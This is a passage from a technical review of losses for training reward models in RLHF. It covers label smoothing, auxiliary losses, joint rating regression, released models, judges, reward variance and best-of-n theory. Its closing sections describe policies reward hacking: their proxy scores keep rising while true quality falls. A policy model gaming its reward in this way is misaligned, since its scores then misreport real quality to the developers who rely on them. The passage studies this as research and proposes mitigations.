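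In theory, label smoothing should steady the scores, but it should improve accuracy only if it keeps the network from learning individual labeling mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested it with ε = 0.1 on reward models built from Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With 400,000 training pairs, the RewardBench score rose 2.4 points for Gemma and did not change for Mistral. With 40,000, it fell 3.4 points for Gemma and rose 3.9 for Mistral. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, Gemma's accuracy fell 0.6 points with the larger training set and 0.3 with the smaller.

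The formula printed in their paper has log σ(d) in both places, but the second should be log σ(−d). The printed version reduces to 0.8 times the Bradley-Terry loss, and that scaling would make almost no difference to training with AdamW, the optimiser they used. If the error is only in the paper, smoothing had no consistent benefit. If the training code has the same error, the changes of up to 3.9 points are mostly variation between runs, and many smaller differences between reward models of this size mean little.

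### Training the network to keep writing

Yang and colleagues argue that the large early errors of a reward model's new, random head can distort the hidden states and damage what they encode about text. Their remedy is to keep the original output layer, which predicts the next token, and to continue training it alongside the reward head:

L = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text-generation loss

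The simplest text-generation loss trains the network to give a high probability to the text of the chosen answer. It needs no new labels, and the developer can discard the extra output layer after training.

One experiment supports the argument about distortion. The table shows the Gemma model's accuracy on HHH-Alignment. In the frozen version, only the reward head is trained, so the hidden states don't change.

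| Training pairs | Frozen hidden states | Bradley-Terry | With text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

Training the whole network gave worse results than keeping the hidden states fixed when there were 8,000 training pairs, but better results when there were more. Adding the text-generation loss gave the best results at every data size. On held-out pairs from the training collection, it beat the plain loss by 2.9 points with 8,000 training pairs and by 1.1 points with 400,000. The added loss helped most when training data were scarce or the test data differed from the training data.

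In these experiments, the models with the text-generation loss also had a two-layer reward head, while the plain Bradley-Terry models had a linear one. The RewardBench results below use a linear head throughout. They include a second version of the text-generation term, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the probabilities of the two texts. This version is a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

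| Training | Gemma, 400,000 pairs | Gemma, 40,000 pairs | Mistral, 400,000 pairs | Mistral, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| With DPO-style loss | 70.2 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |

The text-generation loss raised the score in all four settings, by 3.2 to 10.1 points. Most of the largest gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. In a similar comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in full on a larger dataset scored 87.0, while an existing reward model with the same starting model and data scored 84.7.

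The term might also help by adapting the network to the style of the preference data. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen answers with general text from web pages, papers and books. This worked about as well as the original term with 400,000 pairs but less well with 40,000, so adapting to the preference data may contribute when there are few pairs.

### Repeated information, small weights and wrong labels

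The supervision term in the variational model may have a weak effect because it repeats information already in the preference pairs. In UltraFeedback, the attribute scores and the preference pairs are both based on GPT-4's judgements, so the scores add little independent information. Two-stage training on HelpSteer2 data supports this explanation. A second stage on pairs made from the ratings did not improve the score, whereas one on separately collected preferences did.

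An auxiliary term can still be useful when it repeats information already in the labels. The DPO-style loss uses the same pairs and labels as the Bradley-Terry loss, yet it raised the RewardBench score in three of four settings. It affects which hidden states the network develops. Repeating the labels therefore matters less when a term also preserves knowledge that training would otherwise damage.

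The weight alone is also a poor guide to an auxiliary term's influence, because it depends on the units of the loss. In the text-generation experiments, the weight α was 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear head. The default auxiliary loss for an answer y_c to a prompt x is −log σ(β log π(y_c | x)), where π is the probability the network gives to the whole text and β is 0.1. For a 200-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token, this loss is about 20. Multiplied by 0.01, it adds 0.2 to the total, which is substantial compared with the Bradley-Terry loss of 0.693 for a tied pair.

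For long answers, the default loss is almost equal to β times the ordinary negative log-probability, so α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 should act like a weight of 0.001 on the ordinary version. This explains why, in their results with 400,000 pairs, that weight gave 80.2% on HHH-Alignment, close to the default's 79.8%, while a weight of 0.005 gave 77.6%. Accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench was also worse at α = 0.1 than at smaller positive values.

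For the variational model, a small λ can explain the nearly unchanged accuracy in only part of the range tested. If the network predicts equal weights and the target is the earlier example of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102, the supervision loss is 0.15. At λ = 0.0001 it contributes 0.000015, which is too little to matter. At λ = 1 it is large enough to affect training, and the faster fall in KL divergence shows that it did change the predicted weights, but accuracy still hardly moved.

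Wrong test labels can hide an improvement even well below the ceiling. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random and the model's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

e + (1 − 2e)a

If 25% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model scores only 75%, and a true gain of 4 points appears as a gain of 2. Label noise is therefore a serious concern for datasets on which people often disagree. It is a weaker explanation for the variational model, which reached 92.4% on cleaned UltraFeedback. That score means random errors can affect at most 7.6% of the labels, so measured accuracy would still show at least 85% of any true gain. GPT-4's labeling errors may be systematic instead, in which case a reward model can score well by learning to reproduce them.

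No experiment directly distinguishes between these explanations. A developer could distinguish them by training several models with and without the term, using attribute labels from independent annotators, and testing the models on pairs with different levels of agreement.

### Adding attribute ratings

Ratings from another dataset can raise accuracy clearly. Zhang and colleagues, who train ranking and attribute outputs on one shared network, add a squared error on attribute ratings to the Bradley-Terry loss:

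L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ Σ_k (r_k − y_k)²

The first part uses preference pairs and the second uses rated answers, with λ = 1 by default. The pairs and ratings can come from different datasets because the two heads only need to share the network below them. After training, a developer can use the ranking score alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or an average of both.

The table gives RewardBench results for the ranking score with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The extra ratings came from UltraFeedback (240,000 rated answers) in the larger setting and from HelpSteer2 (20,000) in the smaller one.

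| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 |
| Joint training, 400,000 pairs | 72.8 | 96.1 | 45.5 | 78.8 | 70.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 94.7 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 58.4 |
| Joint training, 40,000 pairs | 71.0 | 96.1 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 |

The overall gains of 4.6 and 6.8 points are several times the sampling error. The gain was larger with the smaller dataset, as it was with the text-generation loss. On Chat Hard, however, even the improved models did worse than random guessing.

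The attribute scores improved more than the ranking score. When their mean was used as the reward, a Mistral model trained jointly with 40,000 preference pairs scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. Large preference datasets may therefore be a good way to make up for a shortage of ratings.

#### Extra labels or a better loss

The joint models learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of additional judgements, so the gains in the table don't show that squared error is a better loss than Bradley-Terry. Some baselines also used a different learning rate. Zhang and colleagues took the baseline results for 400,000 pairs from Yang and colleagues' paper, which used a rate of 0.00001, and trained their own models at half that rate.

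A smaller experiment used UltraFeedback for both the pairs and the ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, joint training raised the overall score from 52.9 to 56.4. Most of the gain came from Reasoning, which rose from 36.7 to 49.6, from well below chance to about chance. Chat and Safety fell slightly. This is weak evidence that combining the losses helps when no new judgements are added.

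Another run combined the 80,000 Skywork pairs with HelpSteer2 ratings, keeping only the rated answers that also appeared among the pairs. The ratings therefore added new labels but no new texts, and the model's overall score rose from 65.8 to 69.6. This suggests that extra labels help, although the baseline looks poorly trained because the same paper lists another 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model at 90.9.

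The theoretical argument for joint training uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's weights. A second set of labels cannot reduce this information. According to the paper, joint training therefore lowers the squared error of the scores and, through a lemma linking that error to preferences, improves predicted preferences. But the argument assumes unlimited data, successful optimisation and a network that can fit both tasks. The paper also proves a strict increase in information in only one direction, then claims it for all directions. If the theorem held for real training, putting more weight on the ratings would do no harm.

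The ranking score beat the plain Bradley-Terry baseline with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the attribute loss, but fell slightly below it with a weight of 10. The text-generation loss did much worse in the same test, scoring between about 45 and 65 and always below the baseline. But most of the weights tested were far above the 0.001 to 0.01 that Yang and colleagues recommend. The result also conflicts with the paper's main comparison, where the text-generation loss scored 66.8 or 69.5 with 40,000 pairs and the baseline scored 64.2.

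The two methods score closer together on a larger starting model, Mistral. With 400,000 pairs, joint training scored 79.8 and the text-generation loss 79.5. With 40,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues report 77.8 for joint training and at most 76.4 for the text-generation loss, but Yang and colleagues had reported 77.8 to 78.6 for their own models trained with that loss. By Yang and colleagues' figures, the text-generation loss, which needs no new labels, did at least as well as joint training, which used 20,000 rated answers.

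Better preference data can matter more than either term. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings, and its combined attribute score was 90.4 on RewardBench. The Skywork developers' own ranking model of the same size scored 93.1.

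## What developers of released reward models chose

The experiments that isolate the effect of the loss mostly used modest datasets and a few starting models. Developers' reports extend the evidence to millions of pairs, and most of the models covered here use the Bradley-Terry loss or a close variant. Developers have to choose a loss early because, as Ahrabian and colleagues point out, the training method shapes costly data collection, since labels in one format are often hard to reuse in another.

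### From InstructGPT to Llama 3

InstructGPT's developers used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and kept each prompt's pairs in the same batch to limit overfitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that the reward model overfit after a single pass through shuffled pairs. With nine ranked answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model would train on it eight times in that pass. Batching by prompt also saves compute, because the model processes each of the nine answers once instead of processing two answers for each of 36 pairs.

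Later developers ran into the same problem. *Cheems* (2025) describes a Chinese reward model that learns from partial rankings. Its developers put all the answers to a prompt in one batch if they fit and move the rest to later batches, which loses some comparisons but never repeats an answer. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a reward model that scores research hypotheses on several qualities, with a Bradley-Terry loss for each. The developers leave out any pair whose outcome follows from two others. When they included such pairs, accuracy was near 90% on the training data and below 60% on the test data. In a full ranking of nine items, this rule would keep only the eight pairs of neighbours. Neighbours are the closest in quality, and people make more mistakes on close pairs, so the rule, unlike batching by prompt, would leave only the comparisons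 people are most likely to get wrong.

Meta trained its Llama 2 reward models with a margin in the loss, using about 1.4 million of its own preference pairs and 1.5 million public ones. UltraFeedback's 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, also used a margin, but Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. Lambert writes that using the strength of preference has not become standard practice, and that no modification of the Bradley-Terry loss is accepted as the best.

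InternLM2's developers applied their focal loss to 2.4 million pairs with human and AI labels.

Developers who can check the final answer often use pointwise cross-entropy instead. Lambert describes the usual form of these outcome reward models, in which every token of the solution gets the final answer's label and the loss is the average cross-entropy over all tokens. An early version for school mathematics problems was also trained to keep predicting text, much like the auxiliary term that Yang and colleagues later found helpful, but this did not become the default. Pass-or-fail labels can also be used with other losses, and MARTI-MARS² (2026) uses squared error.

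### NVIDIA's move from ratings to comparisons

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) predicts several attributes of an answer. Liu and colleagues, who built the first Skywork models, say this gives a more detailed picture of what users prefer. They also say that HelpSteer2, a dataset of only about 10,000 pairs, helped make Nemotron the strongest model on RewardBench before their own. NVIDIA combined regression on ratings with a scaled Bradley-Terry loss for its next model, which has 70 billion parameters.

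*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the scaled loss alone. It cites the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, in which the scaled loss beat the plain and margin losses, but that is weak evidence because the experiment reported only one result per loss. Annotators for the new dataset graded 40,476 comparisons but no longer rated each answer separately, so a regression stage would have needed ratings from another dataset.

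The new data made a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on several datasets with a Bradley-Terry loss. On RM-Bench, the model scored 73.6 with the Skywork pairs, 77.3 with HelpSteer2-Preference and 78.5 with all of HelpSteer3-Preference. It scored 82.4 when trained on only the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 8,063 comparisons.

The multilingual model did better mainly because length influenced it less, a bias that RM-Bench tests for directly. When the wrong answer changed from concise to long, the multilingual model chose the concise correct answer 6.4 percentage points less often, compared with 24.8 points for a model trained on the English parts of the data. The English model scored higher on JudgeBench, by 73.7 to 69.4. That benchmark tests whether a model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics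 and coding.

### Plain Bradley-Terry on 26 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million for training. People checked a small part of the data with search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs, guided by similar checked examples. Reward models trained on these labels then helped filter the rest.

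Comparisons made it easier for Liu and colleagues to combine human and AI labels. They acknowledge that scoring answers one at a time has worked better elsewhere, but they considered it impractical to hold people and language models to the same standard.

The pipeline also uses the reward model's predicted probabilities to choose which pairs to label next. If the model gives the correct choice in a checked pair a probability p above 0.5, the pipeline retrieves up to 8(1 − p) similar pairs, rounded up, which is one pair at p = 0.95 and four at p = 0.6. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, the pipeline retrieves eight. In the Bradley-Terry loss, 1 − p is also the gradient weight. InternLM2's focal loss gives hard pairs more relative weight in training, whereas this pipeline collects more pairs like them and has their labels checked, which makes it less likely to amplify a labelling mistake.

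Both generations of Skywork reward models include one built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The first was trained on about 77,000 pairs and averaged 69.1 across seven benchmarks, while the second was trained on 26 million and averaged 85.8. The loss stayed the same, so it can't explain the 16.7-point gain, but batch size and other settings changed along with the data. Scores on the original RewardBench rose only from 93.1 to 96.4, while accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 49.3% to 86.5%.

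More data helped only when it had been selected. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the initial model. In a test of one round of selection, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human checking raised it by 2.3.

Liu and colleagues also made training converge faster without changing the loss. They increased the batch size from 256 pairs to 10,240 and used a constant learning rate, and training reached the same final performance with about 35% less compute.

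Liu and colleagues argue that changes to the loss or architecture had not brought consistent gains, because their first 27-billion-parameter Gemma model still had the best average among Gemma-based models of that size. The evidence is weak, since that model averaged 71.2 and a variant called LDL-Reward averaged 71.0. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues list a Gemma model that uses Dorka's quantile method at 76.7, ahead of the Skywork model's 75.3. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to this series of models.

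### The released models side by side

The models in the table range from 0.6 to 340 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Loss | Training labels | Reason given | Comparison of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (2024) | Focal Bradley-Terry with a score-range penalty | 2.4 million pairs, human and AI labels | Avoid overfitting to easy pairs | Skywork's developers found no overall gain from the focal part |
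| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (2024) | Regression on attributes | HelpSteer2 ratings of about 20,000 answers | More detail about preferences, in the Skywork developers' account | NVIDIA later found regression and scaled Bradley-Terry about equal at 70 billion parameters |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | Bradley-Terry | About 80,000 selected public pairs | Best average in their own test | Eight losses, one result each |
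| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward (2024) | Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | Human ratings and 6,766 graded pairs | Best score in their own test | Regression, three ranking losses and combinations |
| HelpSteer3-Preference models (2025) | Scaled Bradley-Terry | Parts of a set of 40,476 graded comparisons | Better than plain and margin losses in earlier work | Relies on the HelpSteer2-Preference test |
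| RewardBench 2 models (2025) | Bradley-Terry | 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, plus the Skywork pairs | Standard formulation | None; the developers varied the starting model, data, learning rate and epochs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Bradley-Terry | 26 million selected pairs | Other losses had brought no consistent gains | Compared released models, not new training runs |

### What a popular loss can tell us

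Ranking losses have produced successful reward models from as few as about 7,000 pairs and as many as 26 million, so Bradley-Terry is a low-risk choice. Attribute regression has also produced a leading model, with far fewer labelled answers than most ranking models use.

The same record doesn't show which loss is best, because the starting model and data usually change along with the loss. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, and their results show how much these other choices matter. The best score on RewardBench 2 was 64.9 for reward models built on the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72.8 for those built on its instruction-tuned version. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the Skywork pairs to the GPT-4o-labelled ones raised the best score from 63.7 to 73.3.

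The leading models do not each provide independent evidence about which loss works best. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If a base model or dataset is unusually good, the losses used with it will also appear near the top of the leaderboard.

Bradley-Terry may be popular partly because it is convenient. Public preference pairs are plentiful, and Lambert notes that open-source training tools support outcome reward models less. A developer may choose the loss that fits the available data and code without testing another.

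Reports also leave out most failed attempts. The HelpSteer3-Preference report is unusual in mentioning that a first attempt at training a judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed. Developers also withhold some successful models. Liu and colleagues trained a model on a further filtered version of the first Skywork dataset and scored 96.8 on RewardBench, but did not release it because they could not tell whether it had overfitted to the test. The released models are therefore a selected sample, and a loss that failed in many laboratories might never appear in the literature.

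Leading developers of closed models disclose little about their reward models. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025. This suggests that human judgements remained valuable, but we can't tell from job advertisements whether the companies use them for ranking, regression or something else.

### Reward models that write a judgement first

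Some developers have replaced scalar reward models, which produce a single score from a linear head, with generative reward models, or judges. A judge writes a critique of an answer and then states a score or a preference. Wang and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement learning on the same datasets as their scalar models.

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, judge | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, judge |
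|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The judges scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but they started from a different network, a 49-billion-parameter model already trained to reason. With all the data, the judge's RM-Bench accuracy was about 9 points higher in both mathematics and code, while chat and safety differed by less than a point. A starting model with better reasoning could produce this pattern, so the critique may explain only part of the improvement.

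Judges also need more compute than scalar models. A scalar model uses about as much as generating one token, whereas a judge may generate hundreds, so a single assessment can take more than 100 times as much. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best results to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench, but took 32 times the compute of one critique. Wang and colleagues consider judges useful for small evaluations but much less practical for reinforcement learning, which needs scores for huge numbers of answers.

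Scalar models were still competitive with judges in mid-2025. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model led Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results with 84.1, ahead of the best judge at 82.1. On JudgeBench, it scored 80.0, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting. o3-mini was better on reasoning and coding but worse on knowledge and mathematics. Reasoning models have improved a lot since then, so judges probably have a larger advantage on such tasks today.

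The developer of a judge, which has no linear head to fit with a Bradley-Terry loss, faces a similar choice when deciding how to reward the judge's verdicts in reinforcement learning. The reward can depend on ordering two answers correctly, as in a ranking loss, or on closeness to a human rating, as in regression. If the judge writes whole-number scores, two answers will often tie, and a developer who rewards only the correct order has to decide how to treat ties. Averaging many scores for each answer breaks some ties and approximates the mean of the judge's distribution over ratings. A model trained on rating distributions computes its mean rating directly.

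Developers also use judges to label data for scalar models. GPT-4o labelled the larger of Malik and colleagues' two datasets, and several language models labelled pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2. A scalar model trained on such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the judge's preferences, including its mistakes, and can reproduce them at a small fraction of the judge's cost per answer.

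## Effects on the language model trained with the reward

Reward models trained with different losses can have the same ranking accuracy and still produce different policies. Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results well and reinforcement learning results much less well. One possible reason is that reward models differ in how widely they spread the scores of the answers the policy writes.

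### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this spread the reward variance. For one prompt, it is the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the policy, which equals half the average squared gap between two such answers:

reward variance = ½ · average of (r(y₁) − r(y₂))²

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make an answer more probable if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt, and the push is proportional to the difference. If all the likely answers score about the same, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

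(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the training prompts at the start of reinforcement learning. The same limit applies to the true quality of the answers. A small initial gradient could in principle grow quickly and make up the lost time, but the proof rules this out, because low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small.

The limit on training speed does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. In a simplified setting where every possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above all the others and can rank the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it then orders at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly, but training still leads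 the policy to the excellent answer, provided the policy already writes that answer sometimes. The proofs assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

### Equal order, different spread

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C to a prompt with equal probability, and writes a terrible answer D about once in a million attempts. Two reward models score the answers as follows.

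| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.167 |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.0017 |

Both models rank all six pairs correctly and use the same range of scores, so they have the same accuracy and select the same answer in best-of-n. In the narrow model, the gap between the other answers and one that the policy hardly ever writes takes up almost the whole range.

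Without a KL penalty, each small step with the narrow model separates A, B and C by a tenth as much, so the policy needs ten times as many steps to reach the same point. The theorem gives only a minimum slowdown, which here is a factor of 4.6, the cube root of 100.

With a KL penalty, the final policy differs too. If β is 0.05, the best policy under the wide model writes A more than 99.9% of the time. The best policy under the narrow model writes A 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%.

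Multiplying the narrow model's scores by ten or lowering β would solve the problem if the spread were too narrow by the same factor on every prompt. But a reward model may separate poems well and programs badly. A single multiplier can't correct both, so the policy would learn mostly about poems. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another common algorithm, in its original form divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. This evens out the spread but also magnifies meaningless differences between equally good answers.

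### Which losses control the spread

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the spread of rewards depends on the data and the length of training, and neither adding a margin inside the logistic function nor scaling by preference strength caps it. The reward gap also grows more slowly between answers with similar hidden states. This could be a handicap in reinforcement learning, because a policy's answers to one prompt often resemble each other.

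Losses with a finite target control the spread more directly. Margin squared error sets one gap for all pairs. Soft labels, vote shares and ordinal likelihoods make the gap depend on the strength of the preference, although a unanimous vote and an ordinal model's strongest grade put no upper limit on it. Squared error ties the scores to the rating scale but gives nearly equal scores to answers the network can't tell apart. Score centring doesn't control the spread, and InternLM2's range penalty can only limit it.

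All these losses fit the reward model to the training pairs, but the policy's own answers may be quite different from the answers in those pairs. A wide spread of scores also doesn't help if it comes from random errors.

### Testing reward variance on real policies

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with a policy built on Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. ArmoRM's scores served as the true quality, in place of human judgments. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, varying only the training pairs. The share of prompts for which both answers came from the policy itself ranged from 0% to 100% across these models, and the answers for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with the spread of its scores reduced but their order unchanged.

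The experimenters first put all the scores on a common scale, so the variances in the table do not simply reflect different units.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
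| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of reinforcement learning, policies trained with higher-variance reward models had gained more reward from those models, without exception. The correlation between variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed version of ArmoRM than with the less accurate models. During the first couple of epochs, true quality even rose faster with a trained reward model than with ArmoRM itself.

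Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain in true quality (−0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers). This doesn't mean accuracy is harmful, since one of the six models was designed to be accurate and slow. With so few models, even the correlation of 0.83 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.98. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

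Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM, and reward hacking could lower it. With more accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given quality at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

The five Bradley-Terry models differed in spread even though they were trained with the same loss. Training on the policy's own answers instead of UltraFeedback's doubled the variance, from 0.314 to 0.630, so a developer can change the spread considerably through the choice of pairs. The experiment didn't vary the loss, so we can't compare its effect with that of the pairs.

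A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies. Which reward model improved true quality most depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned also rose the most, but true quality did not rise to match. A comparison of losses on one starting policy may therefore not hold for another.

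### Pairwise error in best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection does not depend on the spread of the rewards, so a theory of it can focus on their order. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure a reward model by its pairwise error ε. This is how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, when both answers are drawn from the starting model. Without ties, ε is one minus the ranking accuracy on the starting model's answers.

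Huang and colleagues had earlier assumed a small squared error between the learned and the true reward, and found best-of-n inferior to a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects. Most reward models also learn from comparisons, which never provide a true numerical reward.

#### Why the two errors can diverge

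Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two kinds of error can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Sriraman and Block trace this to the Fisher information. For one comparison, the information about the gap d is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), the same expression as the curvature of the loss. After n comparisons of the same two answers, the variance of the estimated gap is therefore about

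1 / (n σ(d)(1 − σ(d))) = (2 + exp(d) + exp(−d)) / n

The table shows how many comparisons it takes to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.5, and how often a single comparison gives the right order. For wide gaps, each additional point multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 2.7.

| True gap | Right order from one comparison | Comparisons needed to estimate the gap |
|---|---|---|
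| 1 | 73% | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

As the gap between two responses' rewards widens, it becomes easier to learn which response is better but much harder to learn the exact size of the gap. A ranking model can therefore have a tiny pairwise error and a large squared error. The large squared error is harmless in best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the rewards.

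The opposite can happen when the true scores are close together, because small errors can then reverse the order. In general, neither error bounds the other, and the theory doesn't determine whether a ranking or a regression loss would give lower pairwise error on real data.

#### What the pairwise error guarantees

Sriraman and Block judge the selected answers by their win rate, the share of comparisons they win against answers from the starting model. They then ask how far best-of-n falls short of some better target policy. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

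n · ε · log(1/ε) + missed probability

The missed probability measures how much the target policy relies on answers that the starting model writes too rarely to appear among n samples. It shrinks as n grows. The other term grows with n, because choosing the best of n samples can make an answer, and the errors that come with it, up to n times as common. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to sampling and scoring answers can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n is therefore nearly optimal for win rate when n is well chosen.

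However, the limit is too loose to be useful for typical reward models. The best trained model in the Pythia experiment was right on 66% of pairs from the policy, so ε was 0.34. At n = 16, this makes the first term about 5.9, although the shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1. Even if ε were 0.01, the first term would be 0.74 before accounting for the unknown constant.

The limit has to be loose because the same pairwise error can do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on which answers the reward model misjudges. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives the worst 1% of answers the highest scores, while all other answers are ranked correctly. The pairwise error is about 2%, so accuracy on the policy's answers is 98%. Best-of-16 picks one of the bad answers 15% of the time, and best-of-405 does so 98% of the time. If the same 2% error came from confusing nearly equal answers, the selected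 answers would be almost as good as with a perfect ranking. Two losses can therefore produce reward models with the same accuracy but very different results in best-of-n as well.

Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy for this kind of reward hacking. The developer samples n answers, keeps the n/M with the highest scores and returns one of them at random. With M = 20, about a fifth of the returned answers in the example would be bad, whether n is 400 or 4,000. The method works with any loss, but the developer has to choose M.

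The guarantee concerns win rate, which counts a slightly worse answer the same as a disastrous one. A small pairwise error therefore doesn't ensure high average quality, so squared error may still be relevant when a few very bad answers would do serious harm.

### Policies trained on joint ranking and regression

Zhang and colleagues train a ranking output and an attribute-rating output on one shared network, and they tested whether the ratings make the reward model harder to exploit. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. As a measure of true quality, they used a gold score from a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. For PPO, they trained the policy on prompts from Unified-Feedback. For best-of-n selection, they used 1,000 held-out prompts, with n up to 405.

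The reward models used either Gemma or the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as their base. Their preference pairs came from Unified-Feedback in one set-up and from the Skywork dataset in the other. In the Skywork set-up, the policy's prompts therefore differed from those used to train the reward models. The joint models were also trained on HelpSteer2 ratings.

With pairs from Unified-Feedback, the plain ranking model led to clear reward hacking. During PPO, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the ranking model's own score kept rising. In best-of-n with the Gemma-based model, the gold score fell as n increased. Choosing answers at random would have kept it flat, so the answers this model scored highest were worse than average. With the joint model, the gold score kept rising in both tests.

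With Skywork pairs, the results depended on the reward model's base model. The Gemma-based ranking model made the policy's answers more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent. These ratings came from the joint model's own attribute outputs, so they are not an independent check, although the gold model didn't rate the answers highly either. The Mistral-based ranking model showed no clear reward hacking in either PPO or best-of-n.

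This exception is surprising because Zhang and colleagues designed the Skywork set-up as the harder test. But the Skywork dataset has 80,000 selected pairs, while the reward models in the other set-up learned from 20,000. More or better pairs and a larger starting model may have prevented the decline without any change to the loss.

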